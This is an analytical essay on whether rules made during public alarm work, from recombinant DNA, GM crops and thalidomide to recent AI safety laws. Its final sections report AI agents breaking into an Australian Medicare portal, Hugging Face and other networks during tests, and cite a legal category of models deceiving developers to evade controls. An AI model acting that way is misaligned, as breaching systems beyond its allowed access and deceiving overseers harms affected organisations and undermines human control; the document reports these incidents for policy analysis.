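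### Scientists who wrote their own rules

The historian Susan Wright and the philosopher Sheldon Krimsky made the best-known case against the scientists who regulated recombinant DNA. Krimsky had sat on the Cambridge citizens' board and later on NIH's advisory committee. Both argue that molecular biologists kept the decisions in their own hands by limiting the discussion to laboratory safety. Wright adds that the biologists declared the problem solved when regulation threatened their work.

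Wright's strongest evidence comes from the 1977 meeting at Falmouth, which did much to justify looser rules. The chairman's summary letter to NIH reported broad agreement that K-12 could not become an epidemic germ. Wright says the participants agreed much less about whether foreign genes might spread to hardier bacteria or harm an exposed worker. Some of them wrote to NIH to say so. The full proceedings came out almost a year later, after the summary had already influenced policy in Washington.

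Scientists were also lobbying Congress. That summer, more than 100 of them signed an open letter against strict legislation. In September Stanley Cohen circulated unpublished results suggesting that bacteria could recombine DNA from other species naturally, which opponents of the bills used effectively. Cohen was an inventor on Stanford's patent application and advised Cetus, a biotechnology company. The resulting patents eventually earned about $255 million in licence fees and royalties.

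Stanford said a patent would help it control how safely people used the technique. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* finds little sign that this worked, since commercial races and rule-breaking followed.

The people who gained from looser rules pushed for them, but the charge of regulatory capture fails because looser rules were also in the public interest. Later evidence showed that the rules had been too strict for most experiments, so scientists were asking for roughly what a well-informed and disinterested regulator would have done. They had also begun by imposing a pause on themselves, which counts against the charge. The process was still poor. Politicians should have heard about the disagreements at Falmouth, and about who had money at stake, before they let the bills die.

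The complaint about industry is stronger. Drug companies lobbied to soften the bills, and when Congress passed nothing they faced only a voluntary scheme. NIH's committee reviewed some of their plans for large-scale production in closed meetings to protect trade secrets. The rules therefore bound university researchers working with flasks but not companies growing thousands of litres of bacteria. No known harm resulted, and the companies had good reason to comply, since an accident could have revived the bills. But the gap existed because Congress could not agree, and industry lobbying was only one of several reasons for that.

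### Approval costs and the big seed companies

Critics of GM regulation often say that large companies like expensive approval because it keeps small developers out. Estimates of the cost vary widely.

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford, 2007 | One type of GM maize in its main markets | About $6 million to $15 million |
| Phillips McDougall, 2011 | One new trait, from a survey of six large companies | About $35 million of a total of $136 million |
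| AgbioInvestor, 2022 | One new trait, from a survey of large companies | About $43 million of a total of $115 million |

CropLife International, the industry's trade body, commissioned the two later surveys, and the companies supplied the numbers. Both have an interest in making regulation look expensive. The figures also describe traits for maize or soybeans that farmers export worldwide, which need approval from many governments. A crop for one local market should cost much less.

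Even $6 million is a lot of money for a university. Public scientists brought a GM papaya to market in Hawaii in 1998, after a virus devastated the orchards there, but few others have followed. In 2010 Jamie Miller and Kent Bradford found hundreds of published articles on GM traits in fruit, vegetables and other minor crops, but very few of those traits had reached a regulator. The cost of approval is probably a large part of the reason, because it is about the same for a small crop as for a large one. If approval costs $10 million, that comes to $1 an acre for a crop planted on 10 million acres and $1,000 an acre for one planted on 10,000.

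It is not the only reason. Monsanto got approval for an insect-resistant potato in the 1990s but withdrew it in 2001 after big food companies stopped buying it. Patents held by several owners can also make it hard for a university to sell a crop.

Approval costs explain less of the concentration among seed companies. By 2018–2020 Bayer and Corteva sold around 70% of American maize seed and about two-thirds of soybean seed. But Monsanto bought many of its seed businesses in the late 1990s, when American approval was fairly quick and the EU had not yet passed its stricter laws. It wanted good varieties to carry its patented traits. Strong patents and research costs would have favoured big firms anyway. On the 2011 figures, a new trait would still have cost about $100 million if approval had been free. A handful of companies also supply Europe's sugar beet seed, although European farmers grow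 no GM beet.

In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that Monsanto executives had visited Vice President George H. W. Bush in late 1986 to ask for regulation, because they thought the public would not trust unregulated products. This is evidence that a large company wanted some rules, but not necessarily costly ones. The White House had already published its framework in June 1986, and the American rules that followed were fairly light. Reassuring customers is also a different aim from excluding rivals, though Monsanto might have welcomed both.

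The theory fits Europe even less well. Seed companies fought the moratorium and sued over delays, and they bore the costs along with smaller firms. Other groups are more likely beneficiaries. European farmers may have welcomed protection from American competitors, as Sunstein suggested, and the economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman have argued that European pesticide makers had little reason to defend crops that threatened their sales. Both ideas are plausible, but they rest mainly on motive. Public fear and nervous ministers can explain the European rules even if no group pushed for them behind the scenes for its own gain.

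Organic food companies come closest to Yandle's bootleggers. In 2012 several of them helped pay for the campaign for Proposition 37, a California ballot measure that would have required labels on GM food and exempted organic products. They campaigned alongside people who sincerely feared GM food or wanted to know what they were eating. Seed and food companies spent about five times as much opposing the measure, which lost narrowly.

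## Whether these five cases are typical

Five disputes can show how a rule made in fear goes wrong, and sometimes who gained from it, but not how often such rules go wrong. People remember these episodes because they were bitter or expensive, and when a rule prevents a disaster, there is no disaster to write about.

Studying only famous cases can greatly overstate how often rules made in fear fail. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that governments write 1,000 such rules and 100 of them are serious mistakes. If a fifth of the mistakes become famous but only 1% of the sound rules do, people will remember 20 mistakes and 9 sound rules. Anyone who studied only those cases would conclude that about 70% of the rules fail, when the true figure is 10%.

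*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) gives examples of rules that people no longer argue about. Railroad accidents in the nineteenth century led governments to require safety equipment, and mining accidents led to workplace safety rules. These rules rarely appear in lists of regulatory scares.

A collection of disasters has the opposite bias. Bennear (2014), in *Economic Analysis and Policy Regret*, writes that the public commonly puts little pressure on regulators before an extreme event and demands reform afterwards. Someone who studies only such events will nearly always find that regulators did too little.

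### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) made the best-known attempt to count false alarms, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that critics had called overregulation. They found 88 and judged that only four were real false alarms.

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, sets two tests for a case. A government must have acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label. Later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. The paper lists a verdict on every case, and adding these up gives the following totals.

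| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk had to be traded against another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The false alarms were the warning label on the artificial sweetener saccharin, the slow approval of irradiated food, the 1976 swine flu vaccination and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

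Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study counted many uncertain risks as real, sometimes by treating a statistical association as a proven cause or a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a measurement. The complaint looks fair, because the list of real hazards includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe, and Love Canal, where Kuran and Sunstein found no proof of significant harm.

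The test for a false alarm is also very hard to pass, because scientists seldom prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. They counted GM crops as unsettled three years before the National Academies published a reassuring review of the crops.

The share of false alarms therefore depends heavily on the unsettled cases. The four false alarms make up under 5% of all 88 cases. Among only the cases that the study classed as either real hazards or false alarms, the share is 4 out of 32, or one in eight. If half of the unsettled cases also turn out to be harmless, it rises to 20 out of 64, or nearly a third.

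The study also counts a rule as a mistake only if the hazard did not exist, so a rule that was ten times too strict about a small but real hazard would not count. And the 88 cases are all accusations by critics, with no count of the rules that critics left alone. They can therefore show how often critics were right, but not how often regulators were wrong.

Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could check it. They also conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards. Their evidence can't show this, because they did not draw the false alarms and the missed hazards from the same set of risks.

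### Warnings that governments ignored

Hansen and Tickner's chapter appears in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, two reports from the European Environment Agency, which advises the EU. Every case in the first volume, published in 2001, was a missed hazard. In the asbestos case, a British factory inspector described the harm to workers' health in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last uses until 1999. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

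These reports are good evidence that governments can ignore a warning for decades and that the harm can be enormous. They are little help in judging how often a warning should be believed, because the editors chose warnings that had already proved correct.

A better approach is to start with warnings and check later which were true. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how Allan Mazur of Syracuse University did this with 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971. He took them from an earlier researcher's list, so he did not pick them to suit his conclusion. By the time he wrote, scientists knew much more about most of them. Warnings from scientists doing conventional work at established institutions proved true more than twice as often as warnings from officials or citizen campaigners.

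That is a useful clue, though 31 cases is a small number, and all were controversial enough to get on the list. The clue would have misled anyone who applied it to recombinant DNA, because the scientists who raised that alarm were among the most respected in their field.

### A random sample of risks

Research comparing Europe with the United States has shown how much the choice of cases can affect the conclusion. In *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Vogel argued that the two had diverged since the mid-1980s over which risks were politically acceptable. Vogel later described some cases as a "flip-flop", in which the United States had once been stricter and Europe now was. Prominent examples such as GM food made a general European shift toward stricter regulation seem plausible.

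Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tested this on a random sample of 100 risks, drawn from a list of 2,878 that they compiled from lists in 228 sources. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if Europe had the stricter rule, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if the two were equal or impossible to compare.

The average was very close to zero over the whole period and moved only slightly towards Europe after about 1990. Between the first five years and the last five, it rose by 0.12, or by 0.06 with less weight on uncertain scores. A rise of 0.12 is equivalent to six risks out of 100 going from stricter American rules to stricter European ones, with nothing else changing.

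*Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) reports that only 5% of the sample showed the full flip-flop. It also names risks on which the United States became the more cautious side, including tobacco smoke, fine particles in the air and the spread of "mad cow" disease through donated blood. Vogel replied that his claim concerned important risks caused by business. In a preliminary check of the roughly 80 business-related risks in their sample, Wiener and colleagues found the same five flip-flops, or about 6%.

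The sample has its own weaknesses. A trivial risk counted as much as a deadly one. Missing information counted as a tie, and for 12 risks the researchers found no rules on either side. They also compared only the written rules, without checking whether anyone enforced them. But the random sample is much better evidence about regulation in general than a few famous cases, and it makes Europe's treatment of GM crops look unusual.

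The study did not examine whether the rules worked or whether the public was frightened when governments wrote them. *Policy Shock*, a 2017 book, comes closer by comparing how industrialised democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Some governments tightened standards or reorganised agencies, while others made cosmetic changes that hid their inaction. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) point to a large literature on how crises lead to new rules. The variety of responses they describe is a good reason not to treat any one as typical. But each case begins with a crisis, so the book can't show whether rules written in calmer years do better.

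### Drug law after thalidomide

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies worldwide before its makers withdrew it in 1961 and 1962. The United States mostly escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept refusing to approve the drug without better safety data. This is a rare case in which people could see what a regulator had prevented, because other countries had sold the drug.

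Congress responded to the thalidomide scare in October 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that new drugs worked. This was an odd response, since thalidomide's problem was safety and the existing safety law had kept it off the American market. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pushing a bill aimed mainly at drug prices, and the scare helped pass a version without most of the price controls.

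In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. A model based on the earlier years predicted that the number would stay near 40. He found little sign that the law had saved patients much money on useless drugs, and estimated that its net cost to them was like a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

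Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until later. During the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, the law roughly halved it again, which is a large effect but smaller than Peltzman's estimate.

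A count of new drugs also doesn't measure how good they were. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products it had approved before the law and found that roughly 1,000 did not work. Peltzman was probably right that the law delayed or prevented some valuable drugs, but he seems to have underestimated the value of knowing which drugs work.

### Limits on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that companies used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would drift upwards and destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. American shoppers began avoiding spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most spray cans.

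In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, before researchers had firmly established its cause, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs. The treaty requires a scientific review at least every four years. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without every country having to ratify the change. They used this procedure in 1990 to turn the 50% cut into a complete phase-out, and in 1992 to bring the phase-out forward to 1996 for rich countries.

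A simulation led by NASA scientists in 2009 estimated that without any limits on CFCs, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. The ozone layer is now recovering. It helped a lot that a few companies made most CFCs and could sell the substitutes. Some of those substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut them too. Critics were still calling ozone depletion a false alarm in the 1990s, and it is one of the 88 cases on Hansen and Tickner's list.

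### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Government experts advised President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole country before the next winter. Ford agreed, saying that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution".

One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Officials thought distribution would then take too long. They had some reason to worry, because when the 1957 pandemic arrived, clinics had given only about a quarter of their vaccine. But they didn't discuss the idea much. A British experiment in 1976 also suggested that the virus was mild. Researchers infected six volunteers, of whom four had minor symptoms and two had none.

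Vaccination began in October. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was still very rare, but it was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people. The government stopped the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. The pandemic never came. Hansen and Tickner put federal spending at more than $100 million, and the government later paid $83 million in compensation.

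Preparing the vaccine was reasonable given what officials knew in March. Injecting millions of people in October is harder to defend, since the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak. But the programme was easy to stop once there was evidence against it.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Lawmakers wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in a panic about accounting fraud. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, and the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to a multibillion-dollar fraud the following June. Congress passed the law in July 2002, with three votes against it in the House and none in the Senate. The act created a new regulator for auditors and made executives certify their companies' accounts. Section 404, the most disputed part, required companies to assess their own financial controls and pay an auditor to check the assessment.

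The legal scholar Roberta Romano (2005) called parts of the law "quack corporate governance". She argued that Congress had taken several provisions from existing proposals without looking at research suggesting they would not help. Much the same happened with Kefauver's bill.

The best evidence on Section 404 comes from Peter Iliev (2010). Companies had to comply early only if outside investors held at least $75 million of their shares, and Iliev compared companies just above and below that cut-off. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as the law intended, but they also paid much more for audits and lost market value overall. The result applies only to small companies, which could least afford the fixed costs.

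Regulators simplified the audit standard in 2007. In 2010, eight years after the original rule, Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's check. The original rule looks miscalibrated for small companies but defensible for large ones.

### Technologies held back despite their value

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for technologies that people declined to pursue even though they seemed valuable. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from three case studies by Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger. They cover nuclear power, geoengineering (here meaning spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet), and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

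The potential benefits were large. Korzekwa estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a direct cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers ran the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

Korzekwa thinks restraint lasts mainly when strong social norms support enforceable rules. A drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers would risk a penalty and lose its standing with doctors. Regulators also have a reason to keep saying no, since people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for rejecting something useful.

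Restraint can also reinforce itself. If nobody builds a technology, it stays expensive and unfamiliar, which makes it easier to reject. Opponents of geoengineering experiments say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, which scientists can hardly do without experiments. Scientists have the most influence while a field is young. After a prominent researcher broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

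Korzekwa mainly questions how tempting these technologies were. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits millions of people a little, so no company could collect most of the gain. The choice of cases is also a problem. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* explains that the group picks promising examples of restraint. Without cases in which restraint failed, we can't tell whether strong norms caused it in the others.

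Restraint that lasts may also be a mistake. Korzekwa considers public support for the current nuclear safety regime "gravely mistaken".

### Which features go with good results?

Rules that officials could easily change when evidence arrived seem to have done better. NIH loosened its recombinant DNA rules this way, and the members of the Montreal Protocol tightened theirs. The swine flu programme failed, but stopping it quickly limited the damage. A good substitute also helps. Companies replaced CFCs fairly cheaply, whereas utilities often replaced reactors with coal. Hansen and Tickner similarly found that the saccharin scare, one of the false alarms they studied, did less harm because companies could develop other sweeteners.

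The nine cases, five main episodes and four shorter ones, are weak evidence because there are so few of them and nobody picked them at random. Suppose four of the nine went well, and four of the nine shared some feature. By luck alone, at least three of the four successes would have that feature about one time in six. Anyone who checks six unrelated features should therefore expect about one to look important.

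Cause and effect may also run the other way. Officials find it easier to revise a rule when the dispute is technical and few people are angry, and such a rule might have turned out well without a revision procedure.

A proper test could start with the list of 2,878 risks. Researchers would draw a sample, record how alarmed the public was when governments wrote each rule, and ask people who did not know the level of alarm to judge the results. Without such a test, the best argument for making rules easy to revise is that a mistake does less harm if somebody can correct it.

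## What the record implies for AI rules made during surges of alarm

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the chatbot brought AI into many people's daily lives. Lawmakers wrote most of today's AI rules in the years that followed, before the incidents that frightened people in 2026.

### When the alarm rose

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, and 52% in August 2023. Between the last two of these surveys, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from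 AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Concern has stayed near that level. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with random samples and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

It is less clear whether the summer of 2026 produced a second rise in concern. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 53% in September, after weeks of news about AI agents, which carry out computer tasks by themselves, breaking into other organisations' networks. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported rising concern that same month.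 YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals who worry about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

YouGov surveys people who volunteered for its online panel, and Roser excluded such polls because they can be badly biased. Both results could still be right, because someone can become more worried about a catastrophe without changing their mind about whether AI is useful at work.

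The most quoted figure from September is that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival. The question was about systems that "could potentially" do so, and nearly half of the 73% were only somewhat concerned, so it was easy to say yes. The answers about policy are more informative. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. On the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast.

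People can be concerned about something without giving it much attention. McGuire noted in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI did not appear in Gallup's tracking poll of the issues that matter most to American voters.

### Which rules followed it

| Rule | Main dates | Public concern at the time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, original proposal | April 2021 | Before the jump of 2023 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Agreed December 2023 | Just after the jump |
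| California's SB 1047 | Introduced February 2024, vetoed that September | High and steady |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | High and steady |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed June 2025, signed that December | High and steady |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | High, but before most of the year's incidents became public |

The EU's duties on general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks, are the clearest case of fear-driven regulation. The European Commission's first draft covered particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition, and hardly mentioned general-purpose models. National governments drafted a clause about them in 2022 but left the details for later. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament wrote a full set of duties, and negotiators agreed on a version of it at the end of 2023. Public alarm made the rule stricter, but officials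 already had the idea, much as the EPA had a draft waste law before Love Canal.

The American state laws fit this pattern less well. Their sponsors acted during a long period of steady concern and relied heavily on warnings from AI researchers. In that respect, the laws resemble the first rules on recombinant DNA more than the NRC's rules after Three Mile Island.

### What the laws require

The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any serious risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code published in July 2025 sets deadlines for these reports: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

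California's SB 1047 would have gone further in some ways. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. It would have required developers to maintain the ability to shut such a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised ones did harm.

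A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and protect employees who report dangers. New York then passed its own version. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits. It therefore brings back one of the duties that Newsom had rejected.

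| Law | Who has the main duties | A duty that stands out | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Test for serious risks and reduce them | August 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue over $500 million | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | January 2026 |
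| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large developers | Independent audit every year from 2028 | January 2027 |

### Permission, old models and revision

None of these laws requires developers of general-purpose models to get permission before releasing a model, or has a committee of ministers vote on each one. They therefore avoid the two procedures that did the most damage with drones and GM crops. A company that follows the rules can release its product while the government collects information that might justify stricter rules later. This resembles the disclosure duty that Sunstein suggested for cases with moderate evidence of harm.

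Disclosure is also cheap. Suppose, with invented figures, that these laws cost ten developers $5 million a year each, or $50 million in total. California's law counts damage of more than $1 billion from one incident as a catastrophe. The laws would pay for themselves if they prevented one $1 billion catastrophe every 20 years. A ban that delayed $50 billion a year of benefits would have to prevent 50 such catastrophes every year, or something far worse. It might still be justified, but only by much stronger evidence.

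Applying new rules to half-built reactors was ruinously expensive. Applying them to existing AI models should usually cost less, because a company can publish a document or add a monitoring system without rebuilding the model, though some fixes do require expensive retraining. The EU sensibly gave developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance, whereas American utilities never got a similar grace period for their reactors.

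The laws do less well on revision, and none has a procedure as quick or as open as NIH's. The Commission can change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations without a new Act, and the EU must review the law as a whole at fixed intervals. California's technology department must recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if legislators adopt them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency make such changes itself.

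A threshold measured in computing power will need frequent revision. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. California's law would then no longer cover it, even though it would be just as dangerous.

So far the EU has mainly revised its law by postponing it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The EU has delayed some of these rules, according to *New York Times* reporting relayed in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The Commission said technical standards were not ready, and leaders of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause. Those may be decent reasons for a delay, but neither is evidence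 that the uses are safer than people thought in 2021.

### What the laws miss

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

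California's reporting duty was already in force, but it probably did not apply. The law counts only four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gets hold of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a death or injury results.
2. A catastrophe happens, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
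4. Outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

An agent that enters a foreign health portal and hurts nobody does not obviously fit any of these. New York's law uses the same term, so its shorter 72-hour deadline may not help much. The bill New York's legislature first passed was broader and would have covered a model that acted without a user's request, if the behaviour gave clear evidence of a higher risk of critical harm.

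This is the most serious weakness in the state laws. Reporting small accidents lets engineers learn from them before a large one happens. American nuclear operators must report minor faults even when nobody is hurt.

The EU's law has a different gap. According to Parekh, it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale in Europe, which left an OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in a grey area. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models that also happened during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. A law that applies from the point of sale was reasonable when legislators were thinking about facial recognition cameras, but it is a poor fit for an agent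 that can do damage before it is sold. California handles this better by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

Revenue thresholds spare small firms the fixed costs that seem to have kept universities out of GM crops, but they leave another gap. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell has no revenue, so California's main duties would not apply to it. SB 1047 would have covered such a company because its test was the cost of training.

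### After the incidents

By early December 2026 the incidents had produced many announcements but very few binding rules. In Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had drafted a bipartisan bill in April to require safety testing, but five months later it was stalled, along with dozens of others. Ted Lieu proposed a mandatory "kill switch" after the Hugging Face breach but could not find enough support. Parekh adds that the chairman of the House committee in charge did not expect a vote before 2027.

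President Trump called AI risks a "hoax" in September. A few days later, he announced an "AI Force" that would look for "BAD" while leaving enforcement to existing courts (Lind, 2026, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*). Kornbluh (2026) complains in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the administration has renamed the federal AI testing centre twice but left it inside the Commerce Department. Trump eventually threatened agency action to make companies call the technology "Super Intelligence".

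European commissioners debated tougher rules in September without reaching a conclusion. The EU's AI safety unit has about 40 people, and the Commission appointed its scientific panel on the most advanced models only in June. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. After meeting Xi Jinping that month, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

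American voters are worried about AI and Congress has done almost nothing, contrary to what the theory of availability cascades would lead us to expect. Congress may still act. Superfund passed about two years after Love Canal became famous, and an AI law may likewise come from proposals that already exist. Parekh lists some of them: a federal agency to police AI models, compulsory kill switches, and a ban on models that exceed human abilities. These differ enormously in cost and how easily a later Congress could undo them. Their details deserve attention now, while there is still time to debate them.

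### Do the big companies want rules?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress to create an agency that would license powerful models. Critics such as Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's main AI research group, accused large companies of spreading fear of extinction to get rules that would crush smaller rivals and open-source developers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, likewise accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

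The motive is plausible, since a licence with high fixed costs would suit the firms that could afford it. But Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires more than a motive, and most of the evidence shows large companies trying to weaken regulation.

- *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category.
- France, Germany and Italy tried late in 2023 to replace binding duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had both lobbied for lighter rules.
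- OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.
- In 2025 investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, helped to launch a political fund with more than $100 million. It soon chose as a target Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

Altman himself told the Senate in 2025 that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. The RAISE Act became much weaker between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the bill lost its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

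Anthropic is the AI company most likely to want regulation. It endorsed SB 53, and in 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Yet SB 53 places its main duties on companies as large as Anthropic and spares most of Anthropic's smaller rivals, so it is not the law a company would have asked for to shut out competitors.

So these laws do not look like capture designed to exclude competitors. The weakening of the RAISE Act looks more like "corrosive" capture, though the evidence for that is also incomplete. Governor Kathy Hochul may simply have wanted New York's rules to match California's, a respectable aim. The accusation against large companies would become more serious if Congress adopted a licensing system that did not exempt small developers.

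### How far the old cases apply

Five differences between AI and the older technologies bear on the timing of rules, and most of them cut both ways.

| Difference | Reason to act early | Reason to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Serious harm may come before legislators can react | Detailed rules soon go out of date |
| Ease of copying | Nobody can recall a model after its weights are public | Limits on software are hard to enforce |
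| International rivalry | Close competitors may cut corners on safety | A country that acts alone may fall behind |
| Documented incidents | The hazard is no longer hypothetical | The harm so far has been small |
| Possible irreversible harm | Later rules could not repair it | None, unless the rule is itself hard to reverse |

McGuire cites two studies which found that the abilities of leading AI models had been doubling about every four months. The studies mainly measure the length of task a model can complete, so they do not mean that a model becomes twice as dangerous every four months. But they give an idea of how quickly a rule can age. At that rate, the 18 months that NIH took to loosen its rules after the Falmouth meeting would cover 4.5 doublings, or about a 23-fold increase. The almost eight years that the EU took over gene-edited crops would cover about 24 doublings.

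That makes a law full of technical detail a bad idea, but it doesn't justify waiting for the technology to settle down, which may never happen. General duties to test and report go out of date more slowly, and regulators can change the details if the law lets them.

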